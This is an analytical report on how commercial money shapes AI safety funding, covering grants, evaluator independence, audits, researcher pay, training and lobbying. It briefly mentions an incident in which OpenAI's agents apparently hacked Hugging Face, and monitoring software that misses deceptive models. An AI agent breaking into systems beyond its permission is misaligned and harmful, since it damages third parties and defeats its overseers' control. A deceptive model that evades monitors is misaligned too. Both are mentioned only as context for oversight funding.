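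Companies have therefore given only modest amounts of cash. Including Mercor's fund, the total since 2023 is about $41 million, of which no more than $26 million had gone to named recipients. This assumes that companies paid for all of the AI Safety Fund and the multi-agent call, and that Microsoft supplied all of the money that joined OpenAI's in the Alignment Project. Both figures are too high, since foundations and governments paid part of each pool. By comparison, a single 2026 grant round of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, funded by Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, recommended $63 million.

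Computing credits save donors money only up to the amount a group would have spent on computing anyway. If a non-profit that planned to spend $800,000 on salaries and $200,000 on computing receives $500,000 in credits, it can move its $200,000 computing budget to other uses. It can spend the remaining $300,000 in credits on experiments it had not thought worth paying for. Those experiments may still be useful, but donors save only $200,000. The credits could cost the company less than that if it gives away computing it normally sells at a high margin, or time on chips that would have stood idle.

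Free computing can also increase demand for donations. Assume that each researcher uses $200,000 of computing a year and costs another $300,000 in salary and other expenses (both figures are invented). Nvidia's $50 million pledge would then cover a year of computing for 250 researchers, and their salaries and other expenses would come to $75 million. If universities already employ these researchers, the pledge saves their funders money. Otherwise, it makes new projects possible, but someone else has to pay the staff, and a donor might find that funding people is a better use of money than before.

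Credits also influence which questions researchers study. In August 2026 the AI company Thinking Machines Lab offered grants for safety research on open-weight models, which anyone can download. The grants were worth up to $50,000 in credits for its product Tinker. The company's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) suggests useful topics, including how to improve a model's skill at defending computers without improving its skill at attacking them. But the credits are no use to a researcher who wants to study closed models or write about treaties.

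Companies can give outside researchers access to their models, which donors can't buy. *OpenAI Launches Fellowship to Fund External AI Safety Research* (Waters, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Safety Fellowship, which runs from September 2026 to February 2027, gives outside researchers a stipend, technical support and access to OpenAI's models. A foundation could easily match the stipend, but only OpenAI could let a researcher inspect one of its unreleased models, if it chose to.

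### When the evaluator's client is the lab

A lab's grant for mathematical research creates little conflict of interest, because the lab rarely has a stake in the results. Paying for an evaluation of its newest model creates a greater conflict, because a bad result could delay a release worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and the lab may be able to choose a different evaluator next time.

Suppose an evaluator earns $5 million a year from one lab and expects to keep the contract for four more years. If a damning report raises the chance of losing that contract by 30 percentage points, publishing it costs the evaluator an expected $6 million. The evaluator still has a reputational reason to be honest, since other clients may leave if it approves a model that later causes a disaster. That reason is weak when disasters are rare, or when nobody can tell afterwards whether a better test would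 have caught the problem.

Evaluators have responded to company money in different ways. METR, a non-profit that tests AI agents' abilities and potential dangers, refuses money from AI companies, their executives, and people it works with directly on major decisions about risk. METR told Transformer that it has generally been stricter than this in practice, and has turned down donations to protect its impartiality (*Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*).

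Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI, accepts money from large labs. This policy partly reflects the kind of work it does. An estimate of how fast computing power is growing doesn't determine whether a particular model is safe to release, so a lab has less reason to want it changed. Some risk of influence remains, because Epoch AI also estimates individual companies' spending, and those companies care how they compare with rivals. But readers can check much of that work against other public data, which is rarely possible with a confidential test of an unreleased model.

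An evaluator that refuses company money still depends on the companies for access. METR can test a lab's unreleased models only with the lab's permission, which the lab could withdraw if it disliked a report. A rule giving evaluators a right of access would protect them from this. Donors can't supply the access themselves, but they can fund the policy work behind such a rule.

Anthropic recognises the problem in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company manages the risks of more powerful models. Transformer reports that the February 2026 version recommends that major AI companies have independent bodies review their safety claims, and requires that the reviewers have no financial interest in Anthropic.

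How strict this is depends on what counts as a financial interest. If only owning shares counts, a firm that earns most of its income from reviewing Anthropic could qualify. If fees count too, Anthropic could not pay its reviewers, and someone else would have to. METR's policy already means that any review it carries out has to rely on money from outside the industry.

Donations from AI company employees make the boundary harder to draw. Holden Karnofsky, who led work on the new policy at Anthropic, has pointed out that the company's staff could become a major source of donations for the non-profits best placed to review the company. A reviewer might then get much of its budget from people whose wealth depends on Anthropic's share price, even if it took no money from Anthropic itself. METR's ban on money from executives covers only some of these employees. Transformer found that several other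 safety non-profits, including FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety, had no published policy on gifts from lab employees. The Astralis Foundation, a European funder, refuses money from major AI companies and all their employees.

Philanthropic money can bring conflicts too. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, a group that campaigns to halt AI development, has accused Coefficient Giving of not funding the group because the foundation serves Anthropic's interests. Her group was turned down, and a funder can reject a campaign for many other reasons. Still, an evaluator that depends on one foundation has a reason to avoid upsetting it, just as it would if it depended on a lab.

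Donors have already paid for at least one important check on a lab. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Redwood Research, a non-profit that runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, investigated the hack of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Manifund puts the figure at more than $70 million over two years, which would fit $36 million a year. OpenAI could easily have afforded that amount, but an investigator it paid would have had more trouble persuading outsiders that its findings were complete.

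### Who pays the auditors

Auditing is about to become a larger business. On 3 December 2026, six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) agreed with the White House on dates for carrying out a safety accord they signed in September. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by 31 December each company must set up an internal team to monitor the safety of its models and hire an external auditor to do the same. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that dates for control standards and board reviews follow in January.

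The agreement is a weak source of funding. It is nonbinding, according to a Semafor passage quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), and Faisal adds that a company faces no penalty for missing the deadline. Four weeks is also very little time to find a qualified auditor, so some companies may turn to a firm they already employ.

Since each company hires its own auditor, the companies will presumably pay. That would normally exclude METR, unless it worked for free and its donors covered the cost. If other non-profits with similar rules also stay out, consultancies and start-ups will get most of the contracts, and the groups with the strictest independence policies will have to find other ways to examine the same models.

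The audits reduce the need for donors only if they replace enough of the testing that donors would otherwise fund. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each audit costs $5 million a year, or $30 million for all six companies, and that donors pay $3 million to have the auditors checked. If half of the audit spending replaces tests that donors would have funded, donors save $15 million on testing, and the need for philanthropy falls by $12 million after the cost of checking. If only a twentieth does, because the auditors mostly review paperwork and internal procedures, donors save $1.5 million on testing, and the need rises by $1.5 million. Donors break even when a tenth of the audit spending replaces tests they would have funded.

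That result is fairly favourable to paid audits, because checking a sample of the auditors' work should cost much less than repeating all of it. An independent group could repeat a few tests on each released model and publish any large differences. Other groups could write standards for what an audit has to cover. Governments could pay for both, and donors would then need to fund only what governments left out. The UK AI Security Institute, for example, already has over 100 technical staff and priority access to leading models.

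But the checks may be worth far more than their cost suggests. If all six audits are lenient and no one tests the auditors, the public could trust the models more even though they are no safer. A small donor-funded group that exposed one careless audit would give every auditor a reason to be more careful. The group would need access to the models or the audit reports, and a company could refuse that access under a voluntary accord.

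Changing how the money reaches auditors might help more than adding donations. The six companies could pay into a common pool, and an outside body could assign the auditors and set their fees. The labs would still pay for the audits, but no lab could reward a lenient auditor with another contract. The Stanford philosopher Leif Wenar told Transformer that accountability has to cover the whole industry if companies are to resist competitive pressure. A common pool would fit that description, although the body running it would need to be independent of the six companies.

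### What customers will pay for

Investors can also pay for safety work by backing start-ups. A start-up that sells monitoring software for AI agents can fund its research from sales, and may not need grants once it has customers.

Some philanthropic funders now help to create such companies. Halcyon Futures makes seed grants of up to $3 million to non-profits and venture investments of up to $5 million, sometimes much more. By its own count, it has helped launch 30 organisations and companies, which have since raised $500 million. Manifund's entry for Halcyon covers cybersecurity and biosecurity as well as AI safety, and doesn't separate grants from investment, so it's unclear how much of the $500 million replaced donations for AI safety. The Alignment Project also offered to introduce its researchers to venture capital investors if their work could become a product.

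Coefficient Giving expects to make several investments in for-profit AI and biosecurity companies over the coming years, though grants will remain its main tool. The Against Malaria Foundation, which receives the shares by default, reports that Coefficient expects to have invested several hundred million dollars this way by the end of 2027. The value of the shares is uncertain, and they may turn out to be worthless because the companies are young.

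The arrangement addresses a conflict of interest. If Coefficient owned a tenth of an auditing company and also funded campaigns for compulsory audits, it could profit if the campaigns succeeded. Critics would then have reason to doubt the campaigns' arguments, even if those arguments were right.

Giving the shares away avoids this conflict, but it also means that a successful investment doesn't replenish the money for AI safety. If Coefficient puts $50 million into a monitoring company, gives the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation, and they triple in value, the foundation has $150 million to spend on preventing malaria, and none of the gain goes to AI safety. For the field, the investment therefore costs as much as a $50 million grant. The cost could be lower if Coefficient counted the shares towards money it would have given to fight malaria anyway, or if its investment persuaded private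 investors to invest too.

Start-ups will do best where AI failures directly hurt the customer. A bank will pay for software that stops an agent from emptying the wrong account, because it would bear the loss. A lab will pay for tests that reveal an embarrassing flaw before its customers find it. In both cases the buyer can keep most of the benefit, so the product has little need for a donor once it works.

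Other work has no obvious buyer. A study showing that the most popular monitoring software misses deceptive models would help every bank that uses it, but each bank would prefer that another pay for the study, and the software's maker would not want it published. A method for verifying an AI treaty might find a few government customers, but perhaps only years after the research has to begin. Even companies sometimes rely on grants for such work. Nemesys Insights, a private firm, wrote the bacterial threat prompts with money from the AI Safety Fund. The prompts would have had few potential buyers beyond a handful of labs and governments.

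Growth can also pull a start-up away from the work that first attracted donors. A company that tests models for signs of deception may find that customers pay ten times as much for tests of accuracy, and investors will expect it to focus on those. A lab could also buy the company and might then keep its methods private. An early donor can guard against some of this by requiring the company to publish its safety methods, or by paying it separately for public tests that its customers wouldn't order.

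## Pay, hiring and the supply of safety researchers

Hiring by commercial AI labs raises the pay a non-profit must offer to attract or keep a safety researcher, and it moves people from independent work to company work. Higher pay always costs donors money, but whether a move is a loss for safety depends on what the researcher does at the lab and who takes over the old job.

### What a $10 million grant buys

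Anthropic's job advertisement *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* lists a salary of $350,000 to $500,000, plus shares and benefits. An earlier version listed $315,000 to $340,000. Another of the company's advertisements, *Research Scientist, Frontier Red Team, Emerging Risks*, lists $350,000 to $850,000 for a job on the team that looks for dangerous abilities in models.

METR, the non-profit evaluator, pays almost as well. METR's *Member of Technical Staff* (2026) lists $285,548 to $503,116, while an older METR advertisement for research engineers listed $180,000 to $420,000. On its *Careers* page, METR promises base salaries competitive with the top labs but does not list shares among its benefits. This is a large omission for anyone comparing offers, because Anthropic's outstanding staff share awards had a gross value of $43.9 million per worker at the company's IPO price,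 according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026).

Anthropic's cost per employee is more than $100,000 a month, or $1.2 million a year, according to *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000* (Hale, 2026). That is nearly three times the middle of the alignment salary range, so the figure probably includes share awards.

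University pay is far lower. AI researchers at American universities earned $87,000 on average in 2021, according to *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026). That figure includes PhD students and part-time teachers, so the average for professors is higher.

The table shows how many researcher-years a $10 million grant would fund at the midpoint of each range. The last column doubles the salary to cover overheads, as McAleese did when valuing the labs' safety teams.

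| Post | Annual pay used | Salaries only | With overheads |
|---|---|---|---|
| University AI researcher, US average in 2021 | $87,000 | 115 | 57 |
| METR, older advertisement | $300,000 | 33 | 17 |
| METR, 2026 | $394,000 | 25 | 13 |
| Anthropic alignment, earlier advertisement | $328,000 | 31 | 15 |
| Anthropic alignment, later advertisement | $425,000 | 24 | 12 |
| Anthropic red team | $600,000 | 17 | 8 |
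| Anthropic, average cost of all staff | $1,200,000 | 8 | – |

The midpoint of METR's advertised salary range rose by 31%, and the midpoint of Anthropic's range for alignment jobs rose by 30%. This fits the idea that METR has to keep up with pay at the labs, but two advertisements from each organization are weak evidence, and METR's were for slightly different jobs. At the new salaries, $10 million pays for eight fewer researcher-years at METR than before.

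The extra cost is modest for the field as a whole. If 300 non-profit researchers each received a rise of $94,000, like the one at METR, donors would pay about $28 million more a year. That is 1.5% of what Manifund expects the main safety funders to give in 2026. Matching Anthropic's full cost per employee for the same 300 people would take about $240 million a year. Non-profits avoid most of that cost because some researchers will give up shares to work independently.

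Smaller groups may be in a worse position than METR. EleutherAI's staff could triple or quadruple their pay by leaving, so a 30% raise would not have kept anyone motivated mainly by money.

### When research money raises wages

Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, used American wage data to study government research spending. Most research spending pays salaries, and the number of scientists responds slowly to higher pay, so a significant part of any increase goes to people already doing research.

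Goolsbee found the largest wage effects among scientists in defence-related fields, such as physicists and aeronautical engineers. Conventional estimates of what research money achieves may be 30% to 50% too high because they ignore these effects. If so, an extra $10 million buys as much research as $6.7–7.7 million would have bought at the old wages, so most of the money still pays for additional research.

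When the government funds engineering work, employers outside the programme also have to pay more. *Rerouting the Pork Barrel* quotes Goolsbee's example of computer manufacturers that received no federal money but had to raise engineers' wages because the government was funding electrical engineering elsewhere. Mining and civil engineers, whose work had little to do with defence, did not get the same rises.

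Commercial investment would push up the pay safety non-profits have to offer researchers, even if labs hired none of them for safety work, because someone who can run experiments on large models can usually take a job making models more capable. The effect should be weaker for treaty lawyers and campaigners, whose skills are less useful to a lab.

How much of any extra money goes into higher pay depends on how many new researchers the higher pay attracts. If a 10% rise in pay brings in 10% more researchers, doubling total spending on their salaries raises both pay and numbers by about 41%. If a 10% rise brings in only about 2.5% more, doubling the spending raises pay by 74% and numbers by 15%. Training programmes can make the number of researchers respond more to pay, as in the first case, but only once the trainees are ready to work.

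Donations also raise the cost of hiring safety researchers. A grant that lets one non-profit raise its salaries makes hiring more expensive for the others, and the main safety funders expect to give more than three times as much in 2026 as in 2025. Labs are therefore responsible for only part of any increase in hiring costs.

### Departures from universities

Universities train many of the people that both labs and non-profits want to hire. In 2023, Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson documented industry's growing dominance of AI research. Akcigit and colleagues have since measured the movement of AI researchers directly, by linking the publications of 42,000 of them to American employment records.

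Industry employed 48% of these researchers in 2001 and 68% by 2019. Between around 2010 and the early 2020s, the share of AI academics leaving for industry each year rose from 2.2% to 3.4%. Most of the increase came from young researchers joining large, established companies. About 70% of the academics who left were still in industry five years later.

Pay is an obvious reason for researchers to choose industry over universities. Between 2001 and 2021, earnings at the 99th percentile rose from $595,000 to $1.94 million in industry, but only from $301,000 to $392,000 in universities, in 2015 dollars. The highest offers have since become much larger. *Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”* cites a reported Meta offer of $250 million over four years to a single researcher.

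Akcigit and colleagues compared academics who moved to industry with similar academics who moved to another university. Both groups had chosen to change jobs, so this shows how moving to industry changes someone's work better than a comparison with academics who stayed put. Three years later, those in industry published about 65% fewer papers a year than those who had changed universities, relative to the year before the move, and received 530% more patents. They also earned 63% more.

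A similar fall in publishing would matter to AI safety donors, but the data end in 2021, before ChatGPT was released, and cover AI research in general. A safety team with permission to publish might behave differently from a team working on targeted advertising.

Professors and department heads at four universities disagreed about whether there was a brain drain from universities, according to Fortune's *AI companies court AI PhDs with huge pay packages* (2025). High salaries draw people out of academia, but they can also persuade more students to start a PhD in AI.

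Academic conferences have published more safety research despite departures. Safety papers made up 0.3% of papers accepted by three leading machine-learning conferences in 2019 and 8.3% at two of them in 2026. Most of the 2026 safety papers had no identified link to a dedicated safety organisation or funder. However, the count uses a broad definition of safety that includes interpretability and resistance to attacks, and some of the papers may have little to do with severe harm.

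### Where safety researchers work

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety in 2025 and about 500 on policy, advocacy and other non-technical work. The total was about 1,100, up from about 400 in 2022. The technical figure covers teams working full-time on safety or interpretability.

The technical list has about 90 people at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta, about 130 in university groups and 50 at the UK AI Security Institute. Most of the others work at non-profits and start-ups. The four companies had only about 15% of the researchers on the list, so hiring 50 more from it would take about a tenth of those working elsewhere.

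These numbers are probably too low. The estimates rest on team pages, LinkedIn profiles, publications and guesswork, and they leave out lab employees who work on safety part of the time. A commenter noted that the figures for earlier years had kept rising as more organisations were discovered, and suggested that the true current number might be 50% to 100% higher. MATS, a non-profit that runs research fellowships, has trained 446 people, about 80% of whom now work in AI safety or security. Those roughly 360 alumni would make up a third of the estimated field, which also suggests an undercount.

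Safety researchers move in both directions between AI labs and non-profits. Paul Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 and founded the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, where another former OpenAI researcher, Beth Barnes, started the evaluation project that became METR. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and founded the AI Futures Project. Two of these groups now scrutinise the labs, and they exist partly because the labs had employed their founders.

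*AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reports that safety researchers left both OpenAI and Anthropic within a week in February 2026. In September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic over the risk of human extinction (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye*). David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, quit soon afterwards and called for labs to operate like nuclear plants, according to *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). *Former Google Researchers Are Planning AI-Human Hybrid to Prevent Rogue Models* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) reports that a group of former Google researchers plans to combine human and AI oversight to prevent rogue models.

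These cases can't show which way most people are moving, because the news covers resignations in protest but not ordinary hires. However, donors have made it easier to leave and start a new organisation. Project Tailwind, which Coefficient Giving launched in September 2026, offers founders of AI safety organisations from $200,000 to more than $200 million, depending on their stage, according to Manifund.

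### What a move to a lab changes

A researcher who leaves a non-profit for Anthropic continues to do safety work, and the non-profit can use their old salary to hire someone else. The non-profit loses the difference in value between the researcher's work and the replacement's, while Anthropic gains the difference between the researcher's work and that of whoever it would have hired instead.

Suppose a researcher does work worth 100 a year at a non-profit, and a replacement would do work worth 70. At the lab, better models and more compute would raise the value of the researcher's work to 150, but the runner-up for the job would have done work worth 130. These numbers are invented. The table shows how much the result depends on the replacements.

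| Situation | Loss at the non-profit | Gain at the lab | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both employers can find someone else | 30 | 20 | −10 |
| The lab would have left the post empty | 30 | 150 | +120 |
| The non-profit can't find a replacement | 100 | 20 | −80 |
| The lab would have got the same work from someone else | 30 | 0 | −30 |

The runner-up may also take a safety job elsewhere, which would reduce the loss. If the runner-up instead works on making models more capable, the move looks worse.

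Non-profits can replace junior researchers much more easily than senior ones, at least in numbers. MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and found that the main bottleneck was a lack of senior researchers who could supervise others. Losing a senior researcher can therefore also hold up several junior colleagues. By contrast, MATS reports that about 2,200 people applied for roughly 120 places in its summer 2026 fellowship.

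According to the interviews, some large, established organisations also had headcount limits that stopped them hiring people they could have used. If a lab's safety team has a fixed number of posts, a new recruit takes a place that another candidate would have filled, so the gain is small. The gain is much larger if the lab creates a post for a particular researcher.

Some safety work can happen only inside an AI lab. MATS found that putting a safety method into a commercial model requires engineers to reduce harmful answers without making the model worse at coding, following instructions or getting facts right. Outsiders can't study this properly because they lack the production systems. A researcher who wants to do this work may well be more useful at Google DeepMind than at a university.

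In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Yoshua Bengio (2026), a pioneer of deep learning, argues that safety efforts inside the labs aren't slowing a dangerous race, partly because they can conflict with the goal of making the next model easier to ship. He acknowledges that lab employees have far more information and resources than outsiders. But he also quotes Coxon's description of colleagues who had accepted the race and tried only to make their own work as safe as possible.

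Bengio has an interest in the outcome, since the article invites lab employees to join groups like his non-profit, LawZero. His argument about the race is also separate from the question of who does better safety research. An employee could do excellent research at Anthropic and still help the company by making its products easier to sell or by making it more attractive to recruits.

The case for safety researchers staying outside AI companies is clearest for independent checks, because the value of these checks depends partly on who does them. METR has started embedding researchers in frontier labs to investigate incidents and test how well the labs monitor their AI agents, according to METR's *Member of Technical Staff, Cyberforensics*. This gives the researchers some of an insider's access while they remain METR employees.

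High pay can also change who applies for safety jobs. Fore (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* that Anthropic asks candidates how they would feel if it gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its shares became worthless. One candidate admitted the idea made them unhappy. Lower pay is a crude way for non-profits to select for commitment, though it also excludes committed people who can't afford to earn less.

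### Who trains newcomers

The AI Risk Mitigation Fund, a charitable fund, argues in *The case for independent AI safety funding* that major labs fund established researchers but don't focus on teaching newcomers. The fund was seeking donations, so it had a reason to stress this gap, but economic theory supports its argument, because a lab that spends a year training a researcher gains little if the researcher then joins a rival for higher pay.

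AI labs do more to train safety researchers than they used to. Anthropic and OpenAI now run safety fellowships, and their researchers are among the scarce mentors for MATS fellows, alongside staff from Google DeepMind and independent groups. But MATS says it could not run its upcoming programmes without Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Longview Philanthropy. Donors still pay much of the cost of training people whom the labs may later hire.

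The results of training look good, with some reservations. Of MATS alumni, 80% work in safety or security, and about 10% have co-founded organisations. In a 2024 survey by MATS, one former fellow said that Apollo Research would not exist without the programme. Another thought that the research behind Timaeus would probably have happened anyway, but more than a year later.

A fellowship that accepts about one applicant in 18 would produce successful alumni even if it taught them nothing. In a later survey with 123 respondents, 32 credited MATS with improving their skills, 30 with strengthening their CVs and 24 with professional connections. Better skills increase what the field can do. A stronger CV helps employers find good people, but beyond that it may only help one applicant beat another. The survey was voluntary, and successful alumni were probably more likely to respond.

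Funding training can compare well with funding salaries, even after a large discount for trainees who would have entered the field anyway. Suppose, for illustration, that a fellowship costs $80,000 per person, so a $10 million grant trains 125 people. If 80% stayed in the field and half of those would have entered it anyway, the grant would add 50 researchers. The same money would fund 25 researcher-years at METR's 2026 pay. If 20 of the 50 joined labs, the independent field would still gain 30 people, but someone would have to pay their salaries, and senior researchers would have to supervise them.

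A shortage of supervisors may limit the field more than a shortage of beginners. Safety fellowships together expected to graduate 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2026, about twice the estimated size of the field in 2025. Funding more places for beginners would do little if employers can't take on the people already finishing. Donors might get more from helping experienced engineers and academics change careers, because they need less supervision and could supervise others sooner. BlueDot Impact, which trains people for AI safety work, took over Coefficient Giving's grants for career transitions in September 2026.

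### When AI agents do the research

AI agents could ease the shortage of safety researchers. If an agent can write the code and run the experiments, a non-profit needs fewer people for the same amount of work. Claude already leads about a quarter of Anthropic's AI research and development, and the company's job advertisement for alignment researchers lists automated alignment research among the team's topics.

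MATS nearly doubled its fellows' monthly computing budget between its summer 2026 and autumn programmes. According to MATS, the 12-week summer programme came with a $15,000 stipend and $12,000 for computing, while the autumn programme offered a stipend of $5,000 a month and $8,000 a month for computing. The computing budget is now larger than the stipend. Fellows might spend it on agents or on experiments that need large models, but either way computing now accounts for more of the cost of training a researcher.

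For an experienced researcher at METR's pay, $8,000 a month for computing would be only about a fifth of the combined cost of salary and computing.

The people MATS interviewed expected AI agents to raise the standard for human researchers. Senior engineers catch and correct an agent's bad designs, while junior engineers often accept poor code that someone later has to rewrite. Employers expected that within two to five years they would need fewer juniors to run experiments and more people with the judgement to choose promising questions. This could create a problem later, because today's senior researchers learned much of that judgement by doing junior work.

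AI agents could let donors fund more safety research with the same money. If agents took over 60% of a METR researcher's work and the remaining 40% still needed human judgement, the researcher could complete 2.5 times as much. If the agents cost $300,000 a year, the researcher and agents together would cost $694,000, or about $278,000 for each researcher-year of work. That is 30% less than the $394,000 the researcher costs alone. The saving would disappear if the agents cost $591,000 a year.

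Cheaper research may not reduce the need for donations, because labs can use the same agents to build more capable models sooner. Where compute becomes the main constraint, labs have a much larger advantage over non-profits than they do in hiring. METR can nearly match an Anthropic salary, but no non-profit could match the $1.2 billion a year that Anthropic may be spending on compute for safety research. Donors would do better to fund work that depends on independent judgement or can be done with small public models than to compete with labs on large experiments.

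## Lobbying and election spending

Commercial money can directly increase the need for philanthropic funding when it funds opposition to laws that safety groups support. If an industry campaign doubles the cost of passing a law that requires outside tests of new models, safety groups need more donations to pass it, even though the models are no more dangerous than before.

### Election money on both sides

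Leading the Future is the AI industry's largest super PAC, a type of US political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates. It supports light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that the group launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, the investor Ron Conway and OpenAI's Greg Brockman. The group and its affiliates say they had raised more than $140 million by April 2026, according to *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (Axios, 2026).

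Leading the Future reported no new donations for July to September, the last full quarter before the midterm elections. Brockman withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million after a backlash from OpenAI staff, and Conway reportedly regretted giving at all. By mid-October the network had spent $28.4 million and had over $20 million in the bank. Together, those sums are about $90 million less than it said it had raised. Some of the difference may be costs that the spending count leaves out, or pledges that donors never paid.

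Spending on the elections by safety groups and individual donors also grew, reaching $48 million by mid-October, according to *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026). The largest network, Public First, supports stronger safeguards and has one arm for each party. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) puts spending by AI-focused super PACs at $72.3 million by 6 November, with $27.9 million from the industry side and $44.4 million from its opponents. The opponents include populist committees whose voters may care more about data centres and jobs than about severe harm from advanced AI, so not all of the $44.4 million paid for advocacy aimed at preventing such harm.

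Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts a much larger total, over $180 million in gifts from AI companies, executives and investors to super PACs and groups that don't disclose their donors. This total measures money given, not money spent on races, and includes Anthropic's gifts in favour of regulation.

Industry spending seems to have prompted some of the political donations opposing it. Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency fund, told Curi that he began giving after he saw Leading the Future's early fundraising, because he feared that candidates would be too intimidated to speak. Public First Action, the non-profit in the Public First network, had raised more than $80 million by the end of June 2026, a quarter of it in the previous ten days. Its organisers credited a backlash against the industry's spending, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group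 Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Leading the Future therefore probably increased both the need for donations and their supply. Its effect on the funding gap depends on whether donors like Eliosoff would otherwise have given to safety research or to nothing related to AI.

### Did the election money work?

The most expensive fight was over Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act, who ran in a Democratic primary for Congress in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing Bores, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him, according to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026). Bores lost, as Leading the Future wanted, but the group did not gain a vote against regulation, because the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety and later endorsed "aggressive federal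 regulation" of AI companies.

Two committees linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million backing Darline Graham, a Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina, whose opponent called her "Data Center Darline". It was the industry's largest expenditure on a competitive race, and she lost in November. Candidates backed by Tomorrow Together, a committee that supports regulation of AI and data centres, won all six of their races, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation*.

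These results are weak evidence about the effect of AI money, because Democrats generally did well and most Republicans backed by either AI camp lost. In Florida, Public First's Republican arm spent $857,426 on Scott Singer, who lost to a Democrat backed by Leading the Future. In one poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, but more voters named other issues, such as the cost of living.

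Win rates are even weaker evidence. Fairshake, the cryptocurrency super PAC whose methods the AI committees copied, advertised a success rate of about 92%. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that it had won all 74 races in which its candidate was a clear or likely favourite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones, and that about half of its $154.5 million had backed losers. Leading the Future also spent most of its general election money on safe seats. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) calculated in late October that only 5% of the AI committees' direct spending had gone to contested general election races.

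A committee can also influence politicians without spending anything. White told Michigan Public in June that a major purpose of the AI super PACs was to send a message to other candidates considering a position on regulation. If a candidate drops a safety bill for fear of attack ads, Leading the Future doesn't have to buy the ads, and its low spending is a sign of success.

In 2026, failure looks like the more likely explanation. Axios reports in *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) that Doug Fiefia, a Republican lawmaker in Utah, won a state Senate contest after months of attacking AI super PAC money. Leading the Future even spent $200,000 supporting a co-sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act. By October, Sam Altman was saying that AI money in politics was clearly not working, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

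### Lobbying totals

Lobbying continues between elections and attracts less attention from voters. OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, 22% more than in the second quarter and nearly 60% more than a year earlier, according to *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), a review of disclosures by the news division of the watchdog Project On Government Oversight. Meta alone spent $5.9 million, the most of any large technology company, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026).

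Broader counts of lobbying spending are far higher. Sludge (2026) reports that eleven large technology companies spent more than $105 million on lobbying in 2025. Lobbyists earned almost $130 million that year for AI-related work, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026).

None of these totals measures opposition to safety laws. Federal forms require a company to list the issues it lobbied on but not how much it spent on each, so the $105 million includes work on taxes and antitrust. Anthropic spent more than $3.5 million in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025, and lobbied on issues including defence procurement and AI in health care, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). Some of the lobbying on AI comes from industries that feel threatened by it. The Recording Industry Association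 of America spent more than $1 million in 2025, Bloomberg Government found.

The fate of a single bill can be better evidence of influence than total spending. The GAIN AI Act would have required chipmakers to fill American orders before selling to "countries of concern". It passed the Senate in 2025 as part of a defence bill, but negotiators dropped it after Nvidia lobbied against it, according to *Stop donating to AI safety research*, an Effective Altruism Forum post. Nvidia had an obvious interest in the outcome, and the bill failed at the stage where lobbyists have the most private access. However, it might have failed without Nvidia's lobbying.

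### Charities and advocacy groups

Under American tax law, how much a non-profit can lobby depends on its type. Most safety research groups are charities under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code. Public First Action is a 501(c)(4), or social welfare organisation.

| | 501(c)(3) charity | 501(c)(4) advocacy group |
|---|---|---|
| Tax deduction for donors | Yes | No |
| Lobbying | Limited | Unlimited, if it serves the group's social purpose |
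| Supporting or opposing candidates | Forbidden | Allowed, but not as the main activity |
| Money from foundations and donor-advised funds | Routine | Difficult or impossible |

Charities can lobby more than people often assume. Under the tax code's optional spending test, a charity's lobbying budget can be up to 20% of its first $500,000 of annual spending, 15% of the next $500,000, 10% of the next $500,000 and 5% of the rest, with a total cap of $1 million. A charity with a $10 million budget could therefore spend $650,000 on lobbying, though no more than a quarter of that on urging the public to contact lawmakers. Balanced policy research doesn't count as lobbying.

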